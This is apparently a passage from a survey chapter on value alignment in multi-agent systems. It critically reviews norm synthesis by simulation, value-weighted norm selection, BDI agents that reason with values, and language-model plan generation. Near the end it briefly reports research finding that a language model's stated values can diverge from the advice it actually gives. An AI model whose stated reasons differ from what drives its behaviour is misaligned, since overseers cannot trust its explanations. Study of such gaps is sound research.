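A designer who can score norms can also search for the best ones. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) fix the form of the norms and use a program to choose the numbers in them. They define alignment as the expected score of the final state, and say that this "does not worry about how it got there". Their definition always ignores the path to the final state, whereas under the earlier definition the path cancelled out only with some preference functions.

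The example is a society of 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade taxes. Agents start with random amounts of wealth and are divided by wealth into five equal groups. Four norms set each group's tax rate, each group's share of the common fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most one half), and the fine, twelve numbers in all. At each step the agents pay taxes into the fund, the fund grows by 5%, and the government distributes it among the groups.

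Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Fairness means that evaders end up poor, and its score rises from −1 when no evader is in the poorest group to 1 when all of them are.

The program searches with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random sets of numbers, simulates each set 500 times for ten steps, and combines the better-scoring sets to make new candidates. It carries the five best over unchanged to the next generation, and repeats the process until a score is high enough or progress stalls. In their 2022 paper, Montes and Sierra also searched for norms that serve both values, first by maximising the product of the two scores (adjusted so that two negative scores do not make a positive one) and then by maximising whichever expected score is lower:

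| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (wealth stays as it started) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The searches found norms that scored well on the formulas but had side effects the formulas did not measure. The norms for equality left most evaders as the richest people in the society. The norms for fairness took 72% and 66% of the wealth of the two richest groups at each step, because uncaught evaders rise into those groups. They gave the largest share of the fund to the middle group. They taxed the poorest group at 1% and gave it 2% of the fund, so evaders who fell into it stayed there. But that group has forty members and there are only ten evaders, so the norms also trapped at least thirty honest people in poverty. The norms from the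 last search in the table split the society into two separate wealth groups.

Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value from game theory to measure how much each norm contributes. They add a norm to every combination of the others and take a weighted average of the improvements. For equality, the tax rates account for 0.50 of the total improvement of 0.61, and the redistribution rule for only 0.03. They infer that collecting the taxes is what reduces inequality.

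That inference is doubtful. "Removing" the redistribution rule in this calculation means replacing it with equal shares for all five groups, which is close to what the best rule does. The redistribution rule's low score therefore shows only that fine-tuning the shares adds little. Handing the money back in roughly equal amounts changes relative inequality, while collecting similar percentages from everyone barely affects it, for the same reason that the one-third tax did not change it in the prisoner's dilemma.

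Simulation lets a designer judge norms before anyone has to live under them. This is useful because real outcomes often arrive late and are uncertain (Sileno and Zurek, 2026, *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*). But the judgment depends on how the simulated people behave. In this model, evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, so even the harshest fine the search found, 85%, deters nobody. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to change with the make-up of the society, and they warn that adding a few norms can make the search prohibitively large.

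### Several values at once

In *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) treat each value as a separate objective, so nobody has to decide beforehand how to combine them. Their evolutionary search returns a set of compromises, where each is better than any other on some value and worse on another. The simulated citizens then vote on which to adopt.

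Two experiments reuse the tax society, one with equality and fairness and the other with those two values plus three that belong to particular groups. The richest group wants a large share of total wealth, the second richest wants to gain from redistribution, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. Of the four search algorithms tested, the one with the best average results on two values had the worst on five.

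For two values, Riad and colleagues report a solution that scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness, and conclude that they did better than Montes and Sierra's 2021 norms, which served one value at a time. However, the solution's rate for catching evaders is 92%, above the 50% maximum in their own description of the problem. Its redistribution shares add up to 276% instead of 100%, so unless the program rescales them, the government pays out far more than it has. The comparison therefore does not show that their search works better.

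The vote also reflects the citizens' values only weakly. Each citizen picks one of the norms' parameters at random and votes for the solution that sets it highest, apparently even when that parameter is the citizen's own tax rate. In the five-value case, the winning solution taxes the poorest group at 71%, more than any other group, although that group's only value was a low tax.

### Online institutions

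In all these models, the designer can observe the whole state of the society and knows exactly which actions the norms allow. Few real societies are like this, but some online platforms come close. In *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues therefore limit the problem to online institutions, and give Uber and Amazon as commercial examples. People and programs may enter and leave, but they can act only through the institution's interface. The platform checks each attempted action against the rules, and only actions that comply can change the institution's official state, which is a finite set of observable facts.

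Designers can then measure alignment in that state by translating each value into goals, defining how far a state satisfies each goal, and setting a minimum level that counts as success. To promote a goal, they can enable or block actions, add rules with rewards or penalties, or give participants information that may influence their choices.

Noriega and colleagues assume that the institution cannot see how its participants make decisions. Participants may be incompetent or malicious, or may work for someone with other interests, and they may not share the institution's values at all. So designers who claim that an institution is aligned are describing only its rules, the results and, at most, the software agents it runs itself. The method also requires the owners, builders and users to agree on the institution's values, and Noriega and colleagues do not present it as a general solution to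 value alignment.

Noriega and Plaza, in *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, apply the same approach to a city's water policy. The city might measure sustainability by average water use per person and subsidize water-saving devices to promote it. A household that does not care about sustainability may still install one because it is cheap. Noriega and Plaza assess such a policy by whether it reaches its goals, its direct and indirect costs, and whether each affected group finds it acceptable by its own values.

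The third test can reveal a conflict that the first does not, such as a policy that saves water but harms people who need a lot of it. But all three tests use only the recorded state. If a delivery platform records the time of each delivery but not how long its drivers have gone without sleep, a rule's measured alignment will not fall when the rule exhausts them.

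## Choosing norms by the actions they regulate

In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose norms using judgements about whether actions are good or bad by the standard of a value. On their account, a norm promotes a value if it requires or allows actions that are good by that standard, or prohibits actions that are bad by it. For example, nurses can judge that it is inconsiderate for a robot to race down a corridor at night, even if their hospital has no record of how its robots affect patients' sleep and no simulation that it trusts.

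The method grew out of simpler ones. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) gave each value a number based on its rank, and scored a set of norms by adding up the numbers of the values its norms support. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, also took into account how far each norm promotes a value, but the decision maker had to supply those degrees, which the later method calculates.

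### From a judgement to a score

Each value v has two judgement functions. The function α⁺(a) measures how praiseworthy it is to perform action a, and α⁻(a) measures how praiseworthy it is not to perform it. Both range from −1 to 1, where negative numbers mean blame. Performing an action and not performing it cannot both be praiseworthy or both be blameworthy, so α⁺(a)·α⁻(a) is never positive. But one number need not be the negative of the other. For example, giving blood might score 1 for kindness, while not giving blood scores 0.

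The promotion function π(v, n) turns these judgements into a number from −1 to 1 for each norm n. Serramia and colleagues require any such function to have the following properties:

- It depends only on whether the norm obliges, permits or prohibits the action, and on how the value judges doing and not doing it.
- Obliging and permitting the same action never have opposite effects on a value, and prohibiting it never has the same effect as either.
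- A norm about an action that is neutral for a value is neutral for that value too.
- Obliging or permitting a praiseworthy action never demotes the value, and prohibiting it never promotes the value. For a blameworthy action the reverse holds, and obliging it is at least as bad as permitting it.

Many functions would qualify. Serramia and colleagues propose a linear one:

| Norm | Promotion π(v, n) |
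|---|---|
| Obligation to do a | (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2 |
| Permission to do a | ε · (α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2 |
| Prohibition of a | −(α⁺(a) − α⁻(a)) / 2 |

An obligation to give blood would therefore promote kindness by only 0.5, because nobody deserves blame for declining. The decision maker sets ε between 0, where permissions are ignored, and 1, where a permission counts as much as an obligation. At ε = 1, a ward that allowed its robots to race at night would score as badly for rest as one that required them to.

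The remaining ingredient is a relevance function r(v), which turns the ranking of values into weights. Serramia and colleagues give the lowest rank a relevance of 1, and each higher rank one more than the sum of all the ranks below it, which produces 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Values that tie get the same number. The alignment score of a norm system N is then:

va(N) = sum of π(v, n)·r(v) over every norm n in N and every value v

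### Finding the best set of norms

With 30 candidate norms there are more than a billion possible norm systems, and many of them make no sense. Serramia and colleagues only accept a system that is "sound", meaning that it contains no incompatible or redundant norms. They write the choice as a binary integer program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each candidate nᵢ has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the system includes the norm:

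maximise the sum of xᵢ·va({nᵢ}), subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every incompatible or redundant pair

Commercial solvers such as CPLEX and Gurobi can handle problems in this form. The program can express that two norms should not both be adopted, but not that they work only in combination. In Montes and Sierra's tax society, for example, a fine for evaders has no effect if the chance of catching them is zero, but an additive score would still include the fine's value.

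### Garbage in the street

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with the public civility game, in which agents walk from one point to another and come across garbage. An agent can carry the garbage to a bin or kick it aside, which is quick but may block or hurt somebody else. The values are civility and timeliness. The candidate norms are an obligation to clean up garbage that blocks the agent's way, an obligation to clean up all garbage the agent sees, and a permission to kick garbage out of the way. Any two of these norms are incompatible or redundant, so a sound system contains at most one.

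With civility ranked above timeliness, their relevances are 2 and 1. Serramia and colleagues set ε to 1 and choose the judgements themselves:

| Candidate norm | Civility: do / skip | Timeliness: do / skip | Promotion of civility | Promotion of timeliness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must clean garbage in the way | 0.8 / 0 | −0.5 / 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Must clean all garbage in sight | 1 / 0 | −1 / 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
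| May kick garbage aside | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The first score is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the program selects the obligation to clean up garbage in the way.

The result depends on which norms are on the list. The list omits a prohibition on kicking, which would score higher than all three candidates. Under the same judgements, that norm gets 1 for civility and −1 for timeliness, so its score is 2 − 1 = 1.

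### Why 2 and 1?

Serramia and colleagues say that no relevance function is universally right. They ask only that tied values get equal numbers and that preferred values get larger ones. Giving civility a relevance of 1.1 or 100 would satisfy both conditions, but it would change the norm. If timeliness has relevance 1 and civility has relevance c, the three scores are 0.4c − 0.5, 0.5c − 1 and 1 − c, so the selection changes as follows:

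| Relevance of civility | Selected norm |
|---|---|
| Below 1 (timeliness ranks higher) | May kick garbage aside |
| Between 1 and 1.25 | None, because every candidate scores below zero |
| Between 1.25 and 5 | Must clean garbage in the way |
| Above 5 | Must clean all garbage in sight |

As expected, reversing the ranking selects the permission to kick. But the last three rows all rank civility above timeliness, and their results range from no rule at all to a duty to clean the whole street. A society that has agreed only on that ranking has not agreed on any of these results. Whoever picks the relevance function decides how much delay a clean street is worth, which is a moral question.

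Values unrelated to garbage can also change which norm is chosen. Suppose the society adds two values, such as privacy and piety, that rank between civility and timeliness, and all three candidate norms are neutral to them. The doubling rule then gives civility a relevance of 8. The duty to clean everything scores 3 and the narrower duty scores 2.7, so the agents must now clean the whole street.

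### Choosing without numbers

Some of the same researchers have made related criticisms of their numerical approach. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues say that degrees of promotion are hard to find and can bias the selection of norms. They also worry about "mediocre" norms, which have small positive scores because they promote only less important values. Enough of these can outscore a norm that promotes the most important value.

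*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) describes a method that uses no numbers. The decision maker states only which values each norm promotes. A program ranks the norms by the values they support, then ranks sets of norms so that the sets with the most preferred norms come first.

Their example is an airport border. One candidate norm lets everybody cross freely, which promotes free movement. It is incompatible with all the other norms, which promote safety and include showing a passport, passing a security check and filling in a customs form. Suppose that free movement ranks above safety, with relevances of 2 and 1, and that each norm fully promotes its value. If only promotion counts, free crossing scores 2 and the three checks together score 3, so adding scores selects the checks. The qualitative method selects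 free crossing, because any set that contains the most preferred norm beats any set that does not. Negative scores for hindering a value would also select free crossing here, since the checks hinder free movement, but they don't help when the less preferred norms have no effect on the top value.

Labels that record only whether a norm promotes a value cannot distinguish the two cleaning duties in the civility game, since both promote civility. Serramia and colleagues say finer labels are possible. The qualitative method also shares a weakness with value-based argumentation: a small gain in the top value outweighs any gains in lower ones. I think the choice between the methods depends on whether a designer would rather make up rates for trading one value against another or allow no trade-offs at all.

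### Laws from a survey

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* demonstrates its numerical method on data from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes across Europe. It uses the values of religion and permissiveness to assess whether Sweden, the Czech Republic and Albania should permit or prohibit adoption by same-sex couples, and divorce when it is justified.

The survey did not ask people to rank these values, so Serramia and colleagues assume that respondents who call religion important rank it above permissiveness, and that everyone else does the reverse. They use each group's share of the sample as the relevance of the value it ranks first, and the group's answers about each action as the judgement of that action by that value. For adoption, they use a question on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and for divorce, a question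 on whether it can be justified. They convert the answers to a scale from −1 to 1, assume that not doing an action is exactly as good as doing it is bad, and set ε to 1.

| | Sweden | Czech Republic | Albania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of religion / permissiveness | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.28 |
| Judgement of adoption by religion / permissiveness | 0.44 / 0.61 | −0.09 / 0.12 | −0.64 / −0.58 |
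| Judgement of divorce by religion / permissiveness | 0.56 / 0.76 | 0.01 / 0.32 | −0.33 / −0.18 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | 0.07 | −0.62 |
| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.29 |
| Recommended norms | Permit both | Permit both | Prohibit both |

Sweden's score for permitting adoption, for example, is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. The score for prohibiting an action is the negative of the score for permitting it.

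In this data, the ranking of the values can change only one of the six decisions, although Serramia and colleagues conclude that the choice of norms is sensitive to the value system. In the other five, both groups lean the same way, so any positive weights would give the same recommendation. The exception is Czech adoption, where the method would recommend a ban if religion had a relevance of 2 and permissiveness 1.

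The values themselves have little effect on the scores either. Each judgement appears to be the average answer of one group. If so, weighting the two averages by group size gives the average answer of the whole sample, and dividing the respondents by age or height instead of religion would produce the same scores. It is also odd to conclude that permissiveness counts against divorce in Albania, because the number measures what less religious Albanians think about divorce, which may have little to do with permissiveness.

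So in this example "value-aligned" law is law that follows average opinion, including opinions that many people would call prejudice. The method recommends that Albania ban same-sex couples from adopting because respondents doubt that they make good parents, whether or not they do. The couples count only as respondents like any others, and nothing in the calculation protects them. The Czech permission is also precarious, because the average answer there was about 2.9 on a five-point scale where 3 is neutral. An average slightly above 3 would have turned the permission into a ban.

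Serramia and colleagues present the case as an illustration and say that other assumptions could replace theirs. A designer could add equality as a value or leave the ban off the list of candidates. *Value-aligned AI* says that every candidate norm should be acceptable on its own before the selection begins. Somebody must therefore first decide whether a ban on adoption by same-sex couples is acceptable, and the method does not help with that decision. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* proposes measures of misalignment for groups that would account for minority as well as majority values, but lists them among the tools that researchers have yet to build.

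Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is "inherently utilitarian" and that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value. They also take the value system and the candidate norms as given. When norms emerge from the participants' own behaviour, the method can measure how well those norms fit the values but cannot choose the norms.

### When acts and outcomes disagree

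Montes and Sierra, who judge norms by the states they lead to, object that the earlier versions of this method "implicitly assume a deontological view", in which the link between norms and values needs no evidence from results. Another group calls the approach utilitarian. Both descriptions have some merit, because the method adds up scores and picks the maximum, as a utilitarian would, but the scores come from judgements of actions rather than from measured results.

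The same norm can promote a value under one account and demote it under the other. Suppose the nurses score fast driving at night −1 for rest and refraining from it 1. A prohibition on fast driving then promotes rest by 1, the highest possible score. But suppose the robot also sounds a warning beep every two seconds. It takes four seconds to pass a patient's door at full speed and eight at half speed, so slowing down increases the number of beeps from about two to about four. If the beeps are what wake patients, a simulation of the ward would show that they sleep worse under the prohibition.

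Judging the actions alone cannot reveal this, because the score may depend only on the type of norm and the nurses' opinion of the action. For the same reason, the score does not change if the robots ignore the limit. Sileno and Zurek warn that norms may fail to promote their intended values, and argue that regulators need to keep checking whether they do.

The nurses would probably change their minds once they heard about the beeps, because their judgement was partly a prediction. Other judgements do not depend on predictions, such as the judgement that a robot should not read a patient's private notes for no reason. If nobody ever finds out, the patient sleeps just as well and the painkillers arrive on time, so a designer who scores only sleep and delivery times would find no benefit in a rule against reading the notes. A nurse who thinks that prying is wrong would support the rule anyway.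 The designer could add "the robot has read the notes" to the state description, but only after deciding that the act matters.

Sileno and Zurek point out that rules about conduct also have a practical advantage, because an observer can check conduct as it happens, without waiting for outcomes that may be hard to attribute to anyone. They suggest that a community that broadly agrees on an action's foreseeable consequences can use that agreement to write a rule about the action. The night-time speed limit is such a rule and can be enforced with a log of the robot's speed, but finding out how the beeps affected patients requires asking them how they slept.

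## Agents that reason with values: belief-desire-intention architectures

Even good norms leave an agent with several permitted actions, and nobody can write a norm for every situation. A speed limit, for example, restricts how fast the ward robot may drive, but doesn't determine which of two patients it should serve first or whether it should take a longer route past fewer bedrooms. Some researchers therefore argue that agents must represent values and use them to decide what to do. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) object that earlier systems treated values as labels that programmers attach to actions or plans. These labels can influence an agent's choices, but the agent has no representation of what they mean.

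### The BDI cycle

Much of this work builds on the belief-desire-intention agent, or BDI agent, which follows the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how humans plan. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are the states of affairs it could try to bring about, and they may conflict. Its intentions are the desires it has committed itself to pursuing, and these must be consistent with one another. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe a cycle with four main steps:

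1. The agent's sensors report on its surroundings, and it revises its beliefs to fit.
2. It generates desires from its beliefs and its current intentions.
3. It filters out the desires it cannot realistically achieve, and adopts a consistent set of the rest as intentions.
4. It selects plans for its intentions and acts on them.

For example, a ward robot that finds the lift out of order might give up on fetching linen from the basement and commit to delivering a painkiller on its own floor.

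Most BDI agents choose from a library of plans that a programmer has written in advance. Each plan has a goal that it serves, a condition for when the agent may use it, and a body of actions and sub-goals. The library can be drawn as a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the alternative plans for reaching it, and each plan branches into its steps. The agent needs only one plan to reach a goal, but it must carry out all of that plan's steps.

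When several plans fit the situation, an agent has to choose between them. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017) point out in *No Pizza for You* that programmers often have the agent choose by the order of the plans in a file, or by a fixed criterion such as time or cost. Their own approach is to choose plans based on the user's values.

### Choosing a meal

One example is a robot that orders and serves a meal to an elderly person. Its value tree has three abstract values from Schwartz's theory at the top: self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The next level has four concrete values: the user's desires, health, wealth and sustainability. The bottom level contains goals for the robot, such as serving a healthy meal.

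Each value v has a target T(v) and a value state S(v), which measures how well satisfied the value is at present. The value state decays over time, so a value that nobody has promoted for a while falls further below its target. The value's salience, sal(v, g), says how much it matters to the goal g that the agent is pursuing. Together they determine the value's current importance:

CI(v) = sal(v, g) × f(T(v) − S(v))

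In the implementation, f(x) is x² when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A value that exceeds its target therefore has no importance, and a large shortfall matters much more than a small one. The agent adds each plan's effects to the value states and chooses the plan that leaves the lowest total importance.

Cranefield and colleagues write these effects onto the goal-plan tree as annotations. Added up over choosing, preparing and eating the meal, they come to:

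| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

Some of the figures for the local pizza are averages, because the route depends on the weather. Eating pizza lowers health by 5 points. There is a 50% chance of good weather, which allows a walk to the shop that restores 4 of those points.

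The agent must choose plans for all its goals together, because deciding to have pizza rules out the plan for defrosting a frozen meal. A program therefore turns the tree into constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each plan and a rule that the agent must choose exactly one plan per goal. A standard solver finds the best combination, and the BDI agent carries it out. The solver takes about a quarter of a second on the meal problem, which has 194 variables and 370 constraints.

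Suppose that every target is 100, all four values are equally salient, and the user's value states are 20 for desire, 80 for health, 110 for wealth and 50 for sustainability. This user has plenty of money but has not had an enjoyable meal for a long time. The importance that remains after each meal is:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 5,625 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 7,425 |
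| Frozen meal | 4,900 | 100 | 0 | 1,225 | 6,225 |
| Local pizza | 3,600 | 529 | 100 | 1,722 | 5,951 |
| Multinational pizza | 3,600 | 625 | 0 | 3,025 | 7,250 |

Local pizza wins. If the user had eaten well recently and desire were at 80, the frozen meal would win, with a total of 1,425 against 2,351 for pizza. Pizza adds 20 points of desire in both cases, but raising desire from 20 to 40 removes 2,800 points of importance, while raising it from 80 to 100 removes only 400. With the other values held fixed, pizza wins when desire is below about 34.

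Cranefield and colleagues also report local pizza as the answer, but they list the values as desire, health, wealth and sustainability, then give their states as 110, 50, 80 and 20. In that order, the frozen meal wins by 6,554 to 9,521. Their answer follows only if the numbers stand for wealth, sustainability, health and desire, as in the table above, so the paper probably lists them in the wrong order.

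The multinational's pizza can be the best choice only if the desire for pizza is strong. They say that it wins when wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability does not matter, because it saves money. It is cheaper than local pizza, but the frozen meal is cheaper still and healthier.

### Opposed values and invented numbers

Cranefield and colleagues add the design constraint that opposing values cannot both be important at the same time. They base it on Schwartz's theory, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Wealth belongs with self-enhancement, for example, and sustainability with self-transcendence.

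The formula does not enforce this constraint. Since every value state decays, a user who has neglected both wealth and sustainability will have a large shortfall in each, and both will become urgent. One of the paper's test cases gives all four values equal importance. The constraint also excludes the people who could most use help with a decision, such as a pensioner who worries about both money and the climate. Cranefield and colleagues say that opposed values are not mutually exclusive and that people must balance them. The formula can already calculate such a balance, so the constraint seems unnecessary.

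A more serious problem is that small changes to the numbers can change the result, as with the weights in the civility game. If the frozen meal added 12 points of desire instead of 10, it would beat local pizza by 5,949 to 5,951. It would also win, by 115 to 134.5, if f were the shortfall itself instead of its square. Cranefield and colleagues say that designers could use other functions, and they do not specify the pattern of decay.

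For simplicity, they also keep each target constant over the agent's life. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) criticises the assumption that values are static, giving the example of a society that becomes more aware of environmental problems and wants to prioritise sustainability. The meal robot can register that its user has not eaten sustainably for a while, but if the user starts to care more about sustainability, somebody has to reset the target or the salience.

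The system has a working implementation, but Cranefield and colleagues tested it only on this scenario. They left its performance on larger problems, and decisions that involve several agents, to future work.

### Agents that choose their own norms

Other researchers have added values to BDI agents that already reason about norms, so that an agent can consider both what its society requires and what its user cares about. Montes and colleagues propose that agents also use their values to decide what the norms should be.

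In their proposal, a designer grounds each agent's values in goals that fit the context. An agent can satisfy these goals to varying degrees, and each goal has a threshold for what counts as enough. For example, an agent could measure economic equality by the Gini index. An agent that cares more about equality would have a higher threshold and act on moderate inequality, while one with a lower threshold would act only when inequality was extreme. A draft of *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* adds that these goals are permanent. An ordinary planning program drops a goal once it has achieved it, but an agent that values equality must keep maintaining it after its society becomes equal.

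The draft also explains why a designer should state goals instead of training agents on examples of good and bad behaviour. Examples leave the purpose of an action implicit, and perhaps unknown even to the designer, which makes the system harder to control. Examples are also hard to label, because one action can serve some values and harm others to different degrees.

Agents with such goals would predict the results of a proposed norm, by formal reasoning or simulation, and then agree on norms by negotiation, argument or voting. People would decide what the values mean, and the agents would work out which norms promote them. If people changed the goals, the agents could revise the norms without waiting for a designer.

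*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) objects to artificial moral agents in general because nothing guarantees that they would share our values. Montes and colleagues would reply that humans keep complete control over what the values mean. That control covers the agents' goals but not all the consequences of those goals. In the tax simulations by Montes and Sierra, norms that scored well on a formula for fairness also trapped honest people in poverty. A designer who reads the results can reject such norms, but agents that adopt norms by themselves might not, unless their goals already account for the harm. People who live under the norms would influence them only through the goals that somebody gave the agents.

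Montes and colleagues propose this but present no implementation, and they leave open whose values the agents should have and how to identify those values.

### Value awareness

Osman combines these aims under the name "value awareness". A value-aware system identifies and understands a person's value system, abides by it, and explains its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it. Researchers therefore need methods for learning and representing values, aligning both individual agents and whole societies, and producing explanations that refer to values. The VALAWAI project, which helped fund Osman's paper, uses nearly the same definition.

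Learning might replace hand-set numbers. In work with the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, researchers are collecting cases that describe an action and the patient's condition before and after it. Doctors mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. The researchers will then use a search program to look for the formulas that best fit the doctors' answers. They aim to tell medical staff how well a possible action, or a whole protocol, agrees with the four principles.

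Osman describes the doctors' study as ongoing and reports no results from it. A similar project would use simulations to teach new firefighters the values of their department. In both projects, people make the decisions and the system advises them, a more modest role than the meal robot's. Osman also says research on value-based explanation "remains underdeveloped".

### Is a value-aware agent only an optimiser?

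Cranefield and colleagues describe the mechanism of their value-aware agent as multi-criteria optimisation by a weighted sum. A sceptic could object that the values are just moral names for ordinary criteria, since the robot would serve the same meal if a programmer renamed "health" as "criterion 2". Cranefield and colleagues defend the use of values on the grounds of explanation and consistency across different situations.

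Their example of consistency is a person who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on a birthday. The person puts enjoyment before health when choosing food, but health can still count when choosing transport, so the person should walk to the shop instead of driving. An agent that applies one set of values to both choices can make this connection, which an agent with separate criteria for meals and travel would miss. A user who knows the agent's values may also be able to predict its decisions in situations that no explicit rule covers.

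However, the formula does not ensure this consistency. Salience depends on the goal, so a designer could make health important for meals and irrelevant for transport. The agent would then behave like one with separate criteria. Decay can also make the agent harder to predict, because a user who knows the robot's values but not their current states cannot tell whether tonight's dinner will be pizza.

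The argument from explanation has more evidence. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that uses a BDI agent's goal-plan tree to explain its actions. The explanations use desires, beliefs and "valuings", which are preferences between the available options. An agent that bought coffee from a shop might explain that it had money, that Ann, who has a coffee machine, was not in her office, and that it preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. The program builds the explanation from the same goals, conditions and preferences that led to the choice, rather than producing a plausible story afterwards.

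In Winikoff and Sidorenko's first study, 109 people ranked five explanations of the agent's behaviour. They preferred two that contained valuings, of which one gave specific comparisons and the other also included beliefs. In a second study, with a software assistant, a high ranking was most strongly linked to the presence of valuings. The researchers also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

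People may like an agent's explanation without it making them trust the agent more. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared full explanations, no explanations, and contrastive ones, which say why the agent did one thing instead of another. A full explanation of why a coffee-fetching agent picked up its own staff card has six parts. An explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has only two parts, that it had the card and that it preferred to use its own.

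The study had 104 participants after excluding people who gave inattentive or inconsistent answers. They judged a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that explanations can be too long or too complex.

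These results support the claims that people want to hear about an agent's preferences and that a short answer to the right question works better than a full account. The studies measured preferences, trust and people's own sense of understanding, so they do not show that values make an agent easier to predict. The "valuings" also concerned things like the price and quality of coffee, and it is unclear whether people would respond the same way if an agent explained that it had ranked their privacy below their safety.

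### Adding language models

A BDI agent can only use the plans in its library, so its programmer has to anticipate every situation. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the missing plans. The model receives the agent's goals, beliefs and available actions, with descriptions in ordinary language. It may invent new sub-goals and beliefs but not new actions, which limits what the agent can do.

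They tested this on an agent that had to find its way home on a grid with obstacles, starting with no plans. Four models had five attempts each. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all five, Claude 3.7 in three, DeepSeek V3 in two and Gemini 2.5 Pro in one. Much stronger models have replaced all of these, so the success rates are weak evidence of what is possible now. But a better model would not remove the need for annotations. If the meal robot generated a new plan for dinner, somebody or something would have to estimate its effects on health and wealth before the solver could compare it with the others.

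*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePlanner, a system that uses language models to choose goals for a simulated household agent. Like a BDI agent, it separates choosing goals from planning actions, though it is not a BDI agent in the strict sense. One language model proposes goals, and a second criticises them based on how well they serve seven weighted values adapted from Schwartz. A conventional planning program then finds actions that achieve the goal, or shows that it cannot be achieved.

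Across ten scenarios, ValuePlanner had an average value gain of 17.08, compared with 11.91 for the best of four other methods. Without the critic, its gain fell to 12.42, so the critic accounts for most of the advantage. A language model also did the scoring, although its scores correlated strongly with the judgements of 13 people. A second measure compares the priorities inferred from an agent's behaviour with its assigned weights. ValuePlanner scored 0.80 on this measure and the other methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81, so its behaviour did not reflect its priorities any better than theirs did. The weights are still preset, and they describe the agent's own motives. With one set of weights, the agent preferred leisure to cleaning, which few people would want from a household robot.

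Other projects combine BDI agents with language models, either to make the models more reliable or to make the agents easier to talk to. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) aim to use explicit beliefs and intentions to stop models from contradicting themselves and forgetting their commitments, but they have completed only the first phase of the work. *Let Me Talk to You!*, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, presents ChatBDI, which lets existing BDI agents understand and produce ordinary language. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) classifies hybrids of BDI agents and language models as research prototypes.

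Agiollo and Omicini worry that many developers now leave out beliefs, desires and intentions and let a language model do all the reasoning, which they warn makes intelligent systems harder to engineer properly. Relying on a language model also weakens the case for value-based explanation, because the model's stated values may not be the ones that shape its behaviour. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests for this gap. It asks a model which of Schwartz's ten values it would encourage when advising a user, then compares the answer with the advice the model gives, both with and without written reasoning beforehand. The paper describes cases where reasoning fails to bring values and actions into line. A hybrid agent could have the same problem wherever a language model, rather than the goal-plan tree, weighs the values.

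## Robots and people converging on shared goals

An explanation can help a user understand a BDI agent, but it doesn't change what the agent does next. Researchers who study human-robot teams want both the person and the robot to change. They see alignment as something that a nurse and a ward robot, for example, reach and can lose while they work together.

### What teammates need to share

The idea of shared mental models comes from the psychology of human teams. A mental model is the simplified knowledge that a person uses to describe, explain and predict the world. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) traces shared mental models to a 1993 proposal by Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas. They argued that such models help a team by letting each member predict what the others will need and do.

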